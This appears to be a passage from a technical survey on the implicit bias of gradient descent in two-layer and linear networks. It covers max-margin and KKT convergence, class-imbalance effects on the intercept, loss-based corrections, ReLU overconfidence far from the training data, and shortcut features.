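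The least settled of the three questions is how many units the network needs. Most bounds on the gap between a finite network and the infinite-width flow grow exponentially with time. If the number of units is polynomial in d, these bounds guarantee accuracy only up to a time of order log d, often too short for the network to learn. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) identifies conditions under which a network with polynomially many units stays close to the infinite-width flow for a polynomially long time. Outside such special cases, it remains unclear how wide a network has to be for the global convergence results to apply, according to *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025).

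## Proofs for two-layer ReLU networks of ordinary width

Chizat and Bach's theorem requires hidden units that start out in every direction, which no finite network has. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove a finite-width version for networks whose units cover the directions densely enough. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) say in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* that the number of units needed grows exponentially with the input dimension. A weaker guarantee holds at any width, but it doesn't determine which of several solutions training reaches.

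### Convergence to a KKT point

At finite width, the margin problem concerns the weights themselves:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Here ‖θ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of all the weights in both layers. The scores contain products of weights, so the problem is not convex. At a KKT point,

θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇f(x_i; θ), with λ_i ≥ 0, and λ_i = 0 wherever y_i f(x_i; θ) > 1,

where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. These are the conditions for a linear classifier with ∇f(x_i; θ) in place of the input x_i.

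Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss falls below the threshold, any direction the weights converge to must be that of a KKT point. For a two-layer network with exponential loss, their proof uses log(1/loss)/‖θ‖², a smoothed version of the normalized margin. With n training examples, the two differ by at most (log n)/‖θ‖², which goes to zero as the weights grow.

The proof splits each change in the weights θ into a part that lengthens θ and a part that turns it. Any turning raises the smoothed margin. Since this margin has an upper limit, there must be arbitrarily late times at which θ hardly turns. At these times, the gradient of the loss lies almost along θ, so θ approximately satisfies the KKT condition. For two-layer networks, the same analysis shows that the loss falls like 1/(t log t), while ‖θ‖ grows only like √(log t).

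This argument doesn't rule out θ circling slowly among several KKT points, and Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky prove that this can't happen in networks built from standard layers such as ReLU, convolution and max-pooling, because the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length and so the direction converges. The scores on unseen inputs, divided by ‖θ‖², therefore converge too, and the predicted class eventually stops changing wherever the limiting score is not zero.

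In their experiments on CIFAR images, the normalized margins of the training examples stabilized both in a version of AlexNet that meets the theorem's assumptions and in DenseNet, whose skip connections and biases exclude it from the theorem.

### KKT points with a poor margin

Lyu and Li also show that the limit is the max-margin solution for the network's linear approximation around that limit. A ReLU unit that is off for every training input adds nothing to this approximation, even if switching it on would improve the margin.

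*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden units and no biases. The training inputs are (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both with label +1. At the start, the first unit is on for both inputs and has a positive outer weight. The second unit is off for both, so it receives no gradient and its weights never change. The first unit's weights grow without limit, and its inner weights turn towards the direction (0, 1), midway between the inputs.

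After rescaling so that both training scores equal 1, the first unit has inner weights (0, 2) and outer weight 2, and the second unit's weights are all zero. The squared weights sum to 8. If each unit instead produced the score for one of the two inputs, a sum of about 3.9 would be enough.

The limit is not even a local optimum. Changing the first unit's inner weights to (0.05, 1.8) keeps the score on (1, 1/4) at 1 and lowers the score on (−1, 1/4) to 0.8. The second unit can supply the missing 0.2 with squared weights that sum to 0.39, which brings the total down to 7.6. Smaller changes of the same kind also lower the total, but gradient flow never makes them because the second unit is off.

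The two solutions also differ on unseen inputs. At (2, −0.3), the network that training reaches outputs a score of 0, while the network with a unit for each input outputs 1.8.

Vardi and colleagues note that this outcome has a positive probability under standard random initialization and still occurs when the inputs change slightly. For Gaussian starting weights, the probability is only about 0.6%, including cases where the units swap roles, but the loss of margin can be arbitrarily large. With inputs (±1, 0.01), the squared weights sum to 200 instead of about 4.

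For a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, the KKT point is a local optimum, though not necessarily a global one, if in the limit no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. For a two-layer linear network without shared weights, the limit is globally optimal if no hidden unit ends with all its inner weights at zero. Both guarantees fail for convolutional networks, which share weights.

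### Symmetric data and three extra points

Stronger results need assumptions about the training data. Lyu and colleagues study networks with leaky ReLU units, which compute max(z, γz) for some γ between 0 and 1, so they output γz instead of zero when z is negative. They train both layers by gradient flow on logistic loss. They assume the data are linearly separable and symmetric, where symmetric means that for every input x with label +1, the training set also contains −x with label −1.

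On such data, every network with the largest possible margin computes a linear score. Replacing each unit with two units of opposite weights, scaled down to keep the norm the same, doesn't reduce the margin because the data are symmetric. Each pair computes a multiple of max(z, γz) − max(−z, −γz) = (1 + γ)z, which is linear in the input.

Other KKT points with nonlinear boundaries and smaller margins also exist on symmetric data, so the result depends on what happens early in training. With very small starting weights, all scores are close to zero and every example pulls about equally hard. Each unit then moves almost independently of the others:

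dw/dt ≈ a μ and da/dt ≈ μ·w.

Here w is the unit's vector of inner weights, a is its outer weight, and μ is proportional to the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The component of w along μ grows exponentially, while the perpendicular components hardly change. By the time the scores are large enough to affect the gradient, every unit points along μ or −μ.

From then on, the network behaves like one with two units, which turn towards w* and −w*, where w* is the ℓ2 max-margin direction for a linear classifier. If the starting weights are small enough, a network with m units reaches this solution with probability 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), or 99.8% for ten units. The exceptions are runs in which all units end up on the same side.

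The result is fragile. Lyu and colleagues take any linearly separable dataset, with w* of length one, and add three points, all with label +1:

Hw*, εw* + Kw⊥ and εw* − Kw⊥.

Here w⊥ is a unit vector perpendicular to w*, H and K are large, and ε is small. With w* = (0, 1), w⊥ = (1, 0), K = 1 and ε = 1/4, the last two points are the training inputs in Vardi and colleagues' example.

The first added point lies far from the origin along w*, so it dominates μ and makes the units align with the w* axis. The dataset doesn't include its mirror image with label −1, so units with positive outer weights grow faster than the others and come to dominate the network's output. If the starting weights are small, then with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), training ends at a network equivalent to a single leaky ReLU unit pointing along w*. No unit turns towards either of the other two added points, although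 doing so would give a much larger margin.

The learned boundary is still the best linear boundary for the original data, but its margin is poor compared with what a nonlinear network could achieve. The construction uses only a few points, but they have to lie far from the rest. The construction does not show that an ordinary imbalance between the classes has this effect. But the general version of the theorem only requires many inputs to have large inner products with one direction, and the margin points of the best linear classifier to have nearly the same labels.

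### Nearly orthogonal data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, replace symmetry with the assumption that different training inputs are nearly at right angles. They fix the outer weights at ±1/√m and train only the inner ones, using logistic or exponential loss. If all n inputs have about the same length, the condition is

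‖x_i‖² ≥ (3n/γ³) · max |x_i·x_j|, with the maximum over pairs of different inputs.

Gradient flow then fits the data from any starting point, and the margin problem has only one KKT point, which is the global optimum. At this optimum, every training example lies on the margin. All units with a positive outer weight share the inner weights v, and all units with a negative outer weight share the inner weights u. The matrix of inner weights therefore has rank at most two, whatever the width.

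The decision boundary is linear. If the network has m₁ positive units and m₂ negative ones, its score is

f(x) = (φ(m₁ v·x) − φ(m₂ u·x))/√m,

where φ is the leaky ReLU. Since φ is strictly increasing, the score is positive exactly when m₁ v·x exceeds m₂ u·x. With an ordinary ReLU, both terms can be zero at once, so this step fails. The boundary need not be the ℓ2 max-margin one, but with equal numbers of positive and negative units its margin is smaller by a factor of at most 2/(1 + γ).

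Whether the linear boundary helps depends on the data. For two Gaussian clusters with opposite labels, a linear classifier is the best possible. Frei and colleagues also consider four clusters centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, with label +1 for the first two and −1 for the others. Every linear classifier has a 50% error rate on this distribution. In high enough dimension, the noise makes the training inputs nearly orthogonal, so the network fits every training example but does no better than chance on new inputs from the same clusters. The implicit bias prevents training from finding a nonlinear network that could separate the clusters.

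The condition on the inputs is very strict. For standard Gaussian inputs, it requires the dimension to grow at least like n², up to logarithmic factors. With 100 training examples and γ = 0.5, the stated constants require nearly 100 million input dimensions. The condition is only sufficient, so the same behaviour may appear in much lower dimensions.

Frei and colleagues study gradient descent with finite steps on two-layer networks that use a smooth version of leaky ReLU. They prove that if the data are nearly orthogonal and the starting weights are small, the stable rank of the weight matrix drops to a constant after one step and stays bounded. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2.

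They then trained ReLU networks with biases and 512 hidden units on CIFAR-10, which their theorems do not cover. With TensorFlow's default initialization, the stable rank never fell below 74.0 in a million steps. With starting weights 50 times smaller, it quickly fell to 3.25 and began to rise again only when training and test accuracy started to diverge.

Training and test accuracy were nearly the same under both initializations. Similar test accuracy therefore doesn't imply that two networks have similar weights or make similar predictions on other kinds of inputs.

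The activation function also matters. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) reports simulations in which the stable rank approached 1 for leaky ReLU with a large γ on nearly orthogonal data. For wide ReLU networks on exactly orthogonal data, it approached 2.

### One-dimensional inputs

For inputs on a line, the KKT conditions limit the number of linear pieces in the score. Consider a unit that computes b max(0, ax + c). At a KKT point, its inner weights satisfy

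a = b Σ λ_i y_i x_i and c = b Σ λ_i y_i,

where both sums run over the training points for which the unit is on. The kink is at x = −c/a, and b cancels in this ratio. Two units that are on for the same training points therefore have their kinks in the same place. On a line, these points are always either all those to the right of the kink or all those to the left. Unless a kink falls exactly on a training point, n training points thus allow fewer than 2n kinks, even in a network with a million units.

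Safran and others proved a much stronger bound for classification. According to the summary in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026), if a teacher network with r units produced the labels, training learns a function that needs at most a constant times r units. Labels that change k times along the line can come from a teacher with k + 1 units. The number of linear pieces is therefore at most proportional to the number of label changes, and adding training points between the changes does not raise the bound.

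### Two results from 2026 with squared loss

Recent papers describe similar forms of simplicity under squared loss. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, study regression with gradient flow, vanishingly small starting weights and n exactly orthogonal training inputs of length one. They assume the network has at least on the order of log n hidden units, but far fewer than 2^(n/2).

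The loss provably stays on long plateaus separated by sudden drops. At each drop, one new unit becomes active, fits all the remaining points for which it is on, and then stops moving. An algorithm computes the times of the drops without training the network. In an experiment with six units and 64 training points, the drops came at the predicted times.

A unit that starts out off for a training point stays off for it, because training on the other points, which are orthogonal to it, cannot turn the unit on. This explains the limits on the width. Suppose half of the n labels are +1 and half are −1. The solution with the smallest norm has one unit that is on for all the positive points and another that is on for all the negative points. A random unit is on for all n/2 positive points with probability 2^(−n/2), so for n = 64 a network would need billions of units to be likely to contain one.

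A smaller network has to fit the points in groups. In a rough calculation, each new unit fits half of the remaining points whose labels match its sign, so about log n units are enough. The squared weights of a unit that fits k points with labels ±1 sum to 2√k. Adding these sums over groups of n/4, n/8 and so on gives about 2.4 times the smallest possible total. Town and colleagues prove that the total is within a constant factor of the minimum, and that both grow like √n. They also cite earlier work by Dana and others showing that networks of this width fit the data. Some of that work extends to random high-dimensional inputs.

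Liang and colleagues study regression on general training data. They train with stochastic gradient descent, extra noise, and weight decay, which penalizes the squared weights. They take the width and training time to infinity, and then the noise to zero. In this limit, the inner weights and biases collapse onto finitely many directions, and the learned function is piecewise linear. The theorem describes an infinitely wide network, but it implies that a finite network could compute the same function. In an experiment with two-dimensional inputs, 1,000 hidden units aligned along a few directions.

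The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P counts the ways in which a hyperplane can divide the training inputs. This bound can be useful in low dimension. But when the inputs have at least as many coordinates as there are training examples, hyperplanes can usually produce every possible division. With 100 examples, the bound is then around 10³⁰, far above the width of any real network. The weight decay also makes the objective penalise large weights, so the collapse is not purely an implicit bias.

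### Assumptions that practical networks break

The KKT theorem has the fewest assumptions of the results for logistic loss, but it requires a homogeneous network, which excludes most modern architectures. Experiments suggest that parts of it hold more widely. The rise in the normalized margin that Lyu and Li saw on MNIST also occurred in convolutional networks with biases, though they leave a proof for such networks as an open problem.

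Their theorem for gradient descent with discrete steps requires the score to be twice differentiable in the weights. ReLU networks don't satisfy this, so for them the result covers only gradient flow.

The theorems that identify a specific classifier need much stronger assumptions. The proofs of Lyu and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues both depend on leaky ReLU, and Frei and colleagues conjecture that the boundary may not be linear for ordinary ReLU. Real images are rarely symmetric in the required sense and are far from orthogonal. When all pixel values are positive, for example, any two images have a positive inner product, often of the same order as their squared lengths. Several results also need very small starting weights, and the CIFAR-10 runs show how much the default scale can change the outcome.

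As with linear classifiers, the results for logistic loss describe a limit that training approaches extremely slowly. Vardi cites a result by Shamir that makes this less worrying in the linear case. Long before the direction converges, the classifier has a large enough margin on most of the training data to predict well on new examples from the training distribution. The guarantee does not extend to other inputs.

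## Calculations: why unseen inputs can all fall on one side

Inputs that have nothing in common with the training data can all end up in the same class. A small example, calculated from the max-margin theorems, shows why.

The training inputs are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, n₊ with label +1 and n₋ with label −1. Every input also has an extra coordinate equal to 1, whose weight b is the intercept, so the network's score is f(x) = w·x + b. In the solutions below, w is a linear combination of the training inputs. An unseen input orthogonal to all of them therefore scores b, and unless b is zero, the classifier puts every such input in the same class.

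### The intercept in a fully connected network

A fully connected linear network reaches the ℓ2 max-margin solution, as Yun and colleagues show. To find b, let w_i be the part of w along training example i. A positive example needs w_i + b ≥ 1, and the smallest weight that achieves this is 1 − b. A negative example needs w_i + b ≤ −1, so its weight is −(1 + b). The squared norm is then

n₊(1 − b)² + n₋(1 + b)² + b²,

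which is smallest at

b = (n₊ − n₋)/(1 + n₊ + n₋).

The intercept b is 0.4 for three positive examples and one negative, about 0.79 for 90 positive and 10 negative, and zero for equal numbers. Raising b increases the output on every example, whereas changing w_i affects only one. A larger b therefore reduces the magnitude of w_i needed for each positive example and increases it for each negative one, so b takes the sign of the larger class.

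With 90 examples against 10, unseen inputs score 79% as high as positive training examples, although the two share nothing except the constant coordinate.

The unseen inputs don't have to be exactly orthogonal to the training inputs to be classified as +1. In the same example, w has a component of 0.21 along each positive training input and −1.79 along each negative one. An input that overlaps only with negative examples is still classified as +1 unless its inner products with them add up to more than 0.44.

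### The intercept in a diagonal network

A diagonal linear network of depth two reaches the ℓ1 max-margin solution. The ℓ1 norm depends on the choice of coordinates, so here each training input has a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, apart from the constant. For b between 0 and 1, the norm is

n₊(1 − b) + n₋(1 + b) + b.

Raising b by a small amount reduces the total being minimized by n₊ times that amount and increases it by n₋ + 1 times that amount. So if n₊ is greater than n₋ + 1, b rises to 1. It stops there because the positive examples no longer need any weight of their own. Every unseen input then scores 1, the same as a positive training example.

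A difference of two examples between the classes is enough. With equal numbers, b is zero, and when n₊ = n₋ + 1, every value of b from 0 to 1 is equally good. Except in this tie, the solution is unique, so the theorem of Pesme and colleagues applies for logistic loss.

A less artificial test uses random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, again with the constant coordinate. The next table gives the approximate share of these vectors that each classifier assigns to class +1.

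| Positive and negative examples | b, fully connected | b, diagonal | Random inputs in class +1, fully connected | Random inputs in class +1, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 55 and 45 | 0.10 | 1 | 62% | 99% |
| 90 and 10 | 0.79 | 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 55 examples against 45, the fully connected network is only mildly one-sided, while the diagonal network puts nearly everything in class +1.

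### What counts as a separate example

The max-margin problem has one constraint per training example, and repeating a constraint doesn't change the solution. If the training set contains 90 distinct positive examples and nine copies of each of 10 negative ones, the labels are balanced, but b is still 0.79 in the limit. Because n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of distinct margin points, label frequency can be a poor predictor of which side unseen inputs will fall on.

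Similar examples also count for less than orthogonal ones. If k examples of one class have pairwise inner products r, they affect the ℓ2 intercept as much as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) orthogonal examples. With r = 0.1, 90 examples count as 9.1 and 10 examples as 5.3. If r = 0.1 within both classes and the classes are orthogonal to each other, b falls from 0.79 to 0.25. A large class of similar examples may therefore have less influence than a smaller, more varied one.

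Equal class sizes don't guarantee balanced predictions on unseen inputs, because the lengths of the training inputs also matter. A training input of length L counts as 1/L² of an example, since a longer input needs less weight to reach the same score. With 50 examples in each class and negative inputs twice as long as positive ones, b is 0.59.

Leaving out the intercept makes b zero in this example, but real inputs often share a component that acts as an intercept. Images with positive pixel values, for example, share an average brightness pattern. If every input, including the unseen ones, has the same component of length c, the 1 in the denominator of the ℓ2 formula becomes 1/c². For 90 examples against 10 and c = 0.3, unseen inputs still score 0.72.

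### Before the limit

Copies do matter early in training. At the start every row of the training set pulls equally hard, so the intercept follows the label frequencies. Take 30 distinct positive examples and nine copies of each of 10 negative ones, and train a linear classifier from zero weights by gradient flow on logistic loss. The intercept quickly falls towards log(30/90), about −1.1, which is the best constant score for these labels. (Some deep networks also revert towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs.)

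The copied negative examples soon have high scores and stop moving the intercept, b, while the 30 positive examples keep raising it. When the classifier first gets all the training examples right, b is still about −0.4, so every unseen input falls in class −1. By the time the positive training scores reach about 0.7, b has risen to zero. From then on, every unseen input falls in class +1, though training accuracy has stayed at 100%. In the limit, b is 0.49 of the margin.

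If both classes have the same number of distinct examples, the effect of copying never disappears completely. With 10 distinct examples in each class and nine copies of each positive one, the limiting direction has b = 0, but the actual intercept settles at about 1.05 while the training scores grow without bound. The model therefore still assigns the unseen inputs to class +1, with a probability of about 74%. Their score under the theorem's limiting direction is zero, so their class depends on the part of the weights that stays bounded.

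### Imbalanced classes in high dimension

The same mechanism can cause errors on new inputs from the training distribution. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) studies a linear classifier trained on Gaussian clusters, one per class, in d dimensions. The noise in each input has length about one, and the class means have squared length s/√d, where s is the signal strength. As d grows, the inputs become nearly orthogonal and practically all training examples become margin points. When there are two classes and the means shrink to zero, the paper's formula for the intercept reduces to the one above.

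A new input from the same distribution is then nearly orthogonal to every training input. The useful signal and the random overlaps both contribute amounts of order 1/√d to its score, while the intercept stays roughly constant, so in the limit of large d the classifier gets every new example of the smaller class wrong. With 90 examples in one class, 10 in the other, and s = 1, a classifier without an intercept would get only about 16% of new examples of the smaller class wrong. In simulations with 100,000 dimensions, Mor and Carmon found the predicted 100% error in the worst-performing class.

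With more than two classes, the difference between any two classes' intercepts is proportional to the difference between their numbers of examples. The model therefore assigns inputs with no overlap to the largest class, even if that class has only one more example than the next largest.

The size of b also depends on how fast the intercept learns. If its learning rate is a hundredth of the rate for the other weights, the 1 in the denominator becomes 100, and b falls from 0.79 to 0.4 for 90 examples against 10. (Mor and Carmon state this with the square of the ratio of learning rates, but the rescaling in their proof gives the ratio itself.)

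Mor and Carmon also trained kernel classifiers on features of real images from CIFAR-10, with 500 examples in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. These classifiers had high error on the worst class, particularly with an intercept. The results of fine-tuning a pretrained network only partly matched the theory. Mor and Carmon suggest that one reason is that they did not train the network for very long, whereas the theory describes the limit of infinite training. They leave the effect of early stopping to future work.

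### Can the loss correct the imbalance?

Several common remedies for class imbalance change the loss. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, put three of them in one formula:

ω_y log(1 + exp(ι_y − Δ_y y f(x))).

Reweighting multiplies the loss by ω_y. Logit adjustment adds the offset ι_y, and a third method multiplies the score by Δ_y. Each of these constants can differ between the two labels.

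Giving an example a weight of 9 multiplies its contribution to the gradient by nine, as if the training set contained nine copies of it. Late in training, an offset ι multiplies the contribution by exp(ι), so an offset of log 9 has the same effect. Either change raises the example's score by about 2.2 relative to the others, which becomes negligible as the scores grow. Mor and Carmon prove that gradient descent with logit adjustment has the same limiting direction as with ordinary cross-entropy. Kini and colleagues prove the corresponding result for weights and offsets by minimizing the loss at a fixed norm and letting the norm grow.

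Some more elaborate methods also leave the limit unchanged. Mor and Carmon point out that focal loss, which reduces the influence of easy examples, keeps the exponential tail. Another method creates artificial examples by interpolating between those of the rare class, but these add no effective constraint, because a linear classifier that gives two examples a score of at least 1 also gives every point between them at least 1.

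**Scaling the scores.** Changing Δ_y has a lasting effect because it changes how fast the exponential tail falls. If the loss multiplies the scores of negative examples by 1/9, these examples need scores nine times as high before their pull becomes equally weak. The limit is a max-margin problem in which the two classes need different scores, δ₊ and δ₋, with δ_y proportional to 1/Δ_y. In the orthogonal example with ℓ2, the intercept becomes

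b = (n₊δ₊ − n₋δ₋)/(1 + n₊ + n₋).

It vanishes when n₊δ₊ = n₋δ₋, so with 90 positive examples and 10 negative ones, the negative examples need a margin nine times as large. Mor and Carmon find the same rule in their model: margins inversely proportional to class size minimize the worst-class error when the classifier has an intercept and the dimension is very large.

The factor has to depend on the example's true label. A related method, class-dependent temperature, divides each class's output score by a constant specific to that class, regardless of the example's true label. Mor and Carmon show that this does not affect the solution when there are two classes.

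Scaling the scores doesn't correct the diagonal network. Its norm is now n₊(δ₊ − b) + n₋(δ₋ + b) + b for b between 0 and δ₊. Whatever margins are chosen, raising b by one unit still reduces the first term by n₊ and increases the other two by a total of n₋ + 1. If n₊ is greater than n₋ + 1, the norm is smallest at b = δ₊, where every unseen input still scores as high as a positive training example. Neither paper covers this network, but the calculation shows that a correction can work for the ℓ2 norm and fail for ℓ1.

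Kini and colleagues also find that giving the rare class a smaller scaling factor Δ_y, which eventually helps it, hurts it early in training. This is because an example's influence at a score of zero is proportional to Δ_y. Offsets can compensate during this early phase.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much the early phase matters. The largest training class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, and the test classes were balanced. Test accuracy was 71.9% with ordinary cross-entropy, 72.6% with reweighting, 79.6% with scaling and 80.8% with offsets. Reweighting made little difference, as the limit theorem predicts. Offsets did as well as scaling, even though they have no effect in the limit. Kini and colleagues tuned the offsets and scales on the same images they used to report accuracy, which may have helped both methods. In a separate comparison, adding offsets to scaling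 improved accuracy after 200 epochs but made little difference after 300, when the networks were closer to fitting all the training data.

**Changing the classifier or the data.** Subtracting a constant from the scores after training works even in the limit, because training can no longer cancel it. The right constant depends on the current size of the scores. In the 90-against-10 example, it is 7.9 when training scores are 10. Discarding 80 of the 90 positive examples also makes b zero, but the discarded examples then score zero like any other unseen input. In both cases, small overlaps with the training data determine the class of an unseen input. This can split the predictions between the classes without making them more accurate.

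### ReLU networks and inputs far from the data

The formulas for b are exact for linear networks but only suggestive for ReLU networks. Part of the argument does carry over. At a KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network, the inner weights of every unit are a combination of training inputs. An unseen input orthogonal to all of them therefore affects the units only through their constants c_j, and its score is

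b₁ max(0, c₁) + … + b_m max(0, c_m),

where b_j is now the outer weight of unit j. This is the same number for every such input, so the predictions are again one-sided unless it is zero.

For the orthogonal training set, one network that meets the KKT conditions has two units. The first outputs 1 on the positive examples and 0 on the negative ones, and the second does the reverse and has a negative outer weight. With 90 positive examples and 10 negative ones, the constants are 90/101 and 10/101, so unseen inputs score 0.79, as in the linear network. The formula becomes less reliable when inputs overlap, because an unseen input may activate a combination of units that no training example activates.

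ReLU networks can also give one-sided predictions on inputs far from the training data, even without an imbalance between the classes. Start at the origin and move in a fixed direction u, so that the input is ru for growing r. Each unit with a_j·u > 0 eventually switches on for good, and each unit with a_j·u < 0 eventually switches off for good. Beyond the last switch, the score is

f(ru) = r S(u) + C(u),

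where S(u) is the sum of b_j(a_j·u) over the units that stay on, and C(u) collects their constants. If S(u) is not zero, its sign eventually decides the class. The score then grows in proportion to r, so the logistic probability of that class approaches 100%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for deep ReLU networks with any number of classes. Such a network is also piecewise linear, with finitely many pieces, so a ray eventually stays in one of them. In almost every direction, the confidence in some class then approaches 100%, provided no piece gives two classes identical weights. The theorem makes no assumption about how the network was trained, so it applies to poor classifiers as well as max-margin ones.

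A network can be highly confident in every direction and still predict different classes in different directions. In a linear network, S(−u) = −S(u), so opposite directions lead to opposite classes. A group of unseen inputs will then all get the same class only if they lie in similar directions, for instance because they are all much brighter than the training images.

A ReLU network can assign both u and −u to the same class. Since max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|,

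S(u) + S(−u) = b₁|a₁·u| + … + b_m|a_m·u|.

Along both directions, units push the score towards the class with the same sign as their outer weights. Suppose the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and only 0 has label −1. The function f(x) = 2|x| − 1 classifies all three correctly with scores of ±1, and a small ReLU network can compute it. It assigns every input beyond ±0.5 to class +1, and its score at both 10 and −10 is 19. More generally, if the boundary encloses one class, the network assigns all distant inputs to the other.

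Pixel values have a fixed range, so a real image can't move arbitrarily far along a ray. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence, although confidence can still be high within the range. For bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues propose taking inputs from outside the training distribution, such as noise, and adding a penalty for the most confident prediction in a neighbourhood of each one. They report that this greatly reduces confidence far from the data while leaving test error about the same. Lower confidence alone does not make the predictions less one-sided, because a network that gives class +1 a probability of 51% on every unseen input still puts them all in the same class.

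## Controlled experiments: training data with a planted shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but stops predicting it when the distribution changes. Suppose the training points are (1, 3) with label +1 and (−1, −3) with label −1. The first coordinate is stable, meaning it keeps predicting the label after the change, and the second is a shortcut. The ℓ2 max-margin direction is (1, 3), so the shortcut supplies nine tenths of the score on each training point. If the shortcut flips, a positive input becomes (1, −3) and scores 1 − 9 = −8, while a negative input becomes (−1, 3) and scores +8, so both predictions are wrong. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ max-margin directions, (0, 1) and (1, 1), also misclassify both inputs.

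These wrong predictions are still split evenly between the classes, because they follow the shortcut and its value varies. When all the unseen inputs have the same shortcut value, the predictions become one-sided. If the second coordinate is 3 for every input, positive inputs score 10 and negative ones score 8, so the model assigns them all to class +1. If it is −3, the model assigns them all to class −1. An intercept, by contrast, shifts scores toward the same class in every group of unfamiliar inputs.

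The shortcut dominates here because it is three times as large as the stable feature. If the shortcut's size were 0.3 instead of 3, the classifier would score the flipped positive input at 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 and classify it correctly.

### When the training data include counterexamples

In the example above, the two features agree on every training point, so the data don't show which one is stable. Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, such as a few cows photographed on sand when most stand on grass. If we add (1, −3) with label +1 and (−1, 3) with label −1, the weights must satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest solution is (1, 0), so the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight, however rare the exceptions are.

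In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ask why trained classifiers still rely on shortcuts in tasks where the stable features determine the label and the shortcut takes only two values. They find two causes for linear classifiers.

The first, which they call geometric skew, arises because a larger group of training examples usually includes some whose stable features are less clear, so fitting the group takes larger weights. Suppose the shortcut is ±1, and let w₁ be the weight on the stable feature and w₂ the weight on the shortcut. Among the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, the stable feature is as small as 0.5, but among the exceptions it is always at least 2. The constraints are then 0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. Using the stable feature alone requires w₁ = 2, a squared norm of 4. The max-margin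 solution is (0.8, 0.6), with a squared norm of 1. It fits all the training data, but it misclassifies a new positive input with a stable value of 0.5 and a shortcut value of −1, giving it a score of −0.2.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with the first five digits as one class and the rest as the other. They passed the images through a layer of random ReLU units and added one shortcut coordinate. The norm needed to fit the digits grew with the number of training examples, as the argument requires. At test time, they made the shortcut disagree with the label in every example. The max-margin classifier was less accurate the more often the shortcut had agreed with the label in training.

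The second cause, statistical skew, is a matter of training time. Take the four points (±1, ±1), with a shortcut that agrees with the label in a share p of the training examples. Let a be the weight on the stable feature and b the weight on the shortcut. Under gradient flow from zero on the average exponential loss,

a + b = log(1 + 2pt) and a − b = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The weight a grows like log t, while b converges to ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1 for p = 0.9. The ratio b/a goes to zero, in agreement with the max-margin theorem, but it is still 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. At t = 1,000, the model misclassifies a positive input with an unusually strong shortcut value of −8, but at t = 1,000,000 it classifies the same input correctly.

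To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that opposed it. They built a second dataset by duplicating the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin problem, so any difference between the two trained networks must come from the path of training. For both a fully connected network on digits and a residual network on CIFAR-10, the version trained on the skewed dataset lost more accuracy when they changed the shortcut's size and its relation to the label.

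### Simple features and starved gradients

Other explanations start from simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones also predict the label. The best-known experiments are by Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs so that both halves of each image predicted the label in training. According to Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, that work showed that the bias can persist through training and hurt predictions out of distribution. Shah and colleagues also proved that networks learn a linear feature before a nonlinear one in the first pass through the data.

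Gradient starvation, a hypothesis that Pezeshki and others proposed in 2021, may explain why the complex feature might not catch up. Once a quickly learned feature has raised an example's score from 0 to 5, that example's contribution to the gradient is about 75 times smaller. This leaves little gradient for learning any feature that the network has not yet learned.

Tsoy and Konstantinov analyse two-layer networks that start from very small weights and train on logistic loss. They use a slightly smoothed ReLU. Early in training, the units align much as they do in Lyu and colleagues' result, but the data need not be linearly separable. The units that grow fastest line up with the few directions where

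G(v) = (1/2n) Σ y_i φ(v, x_i)

is largest in absolute value. Here φ(v, x) is the output of a hidden unit with inner weights v. The number of these directions depends on the data and not on the width.

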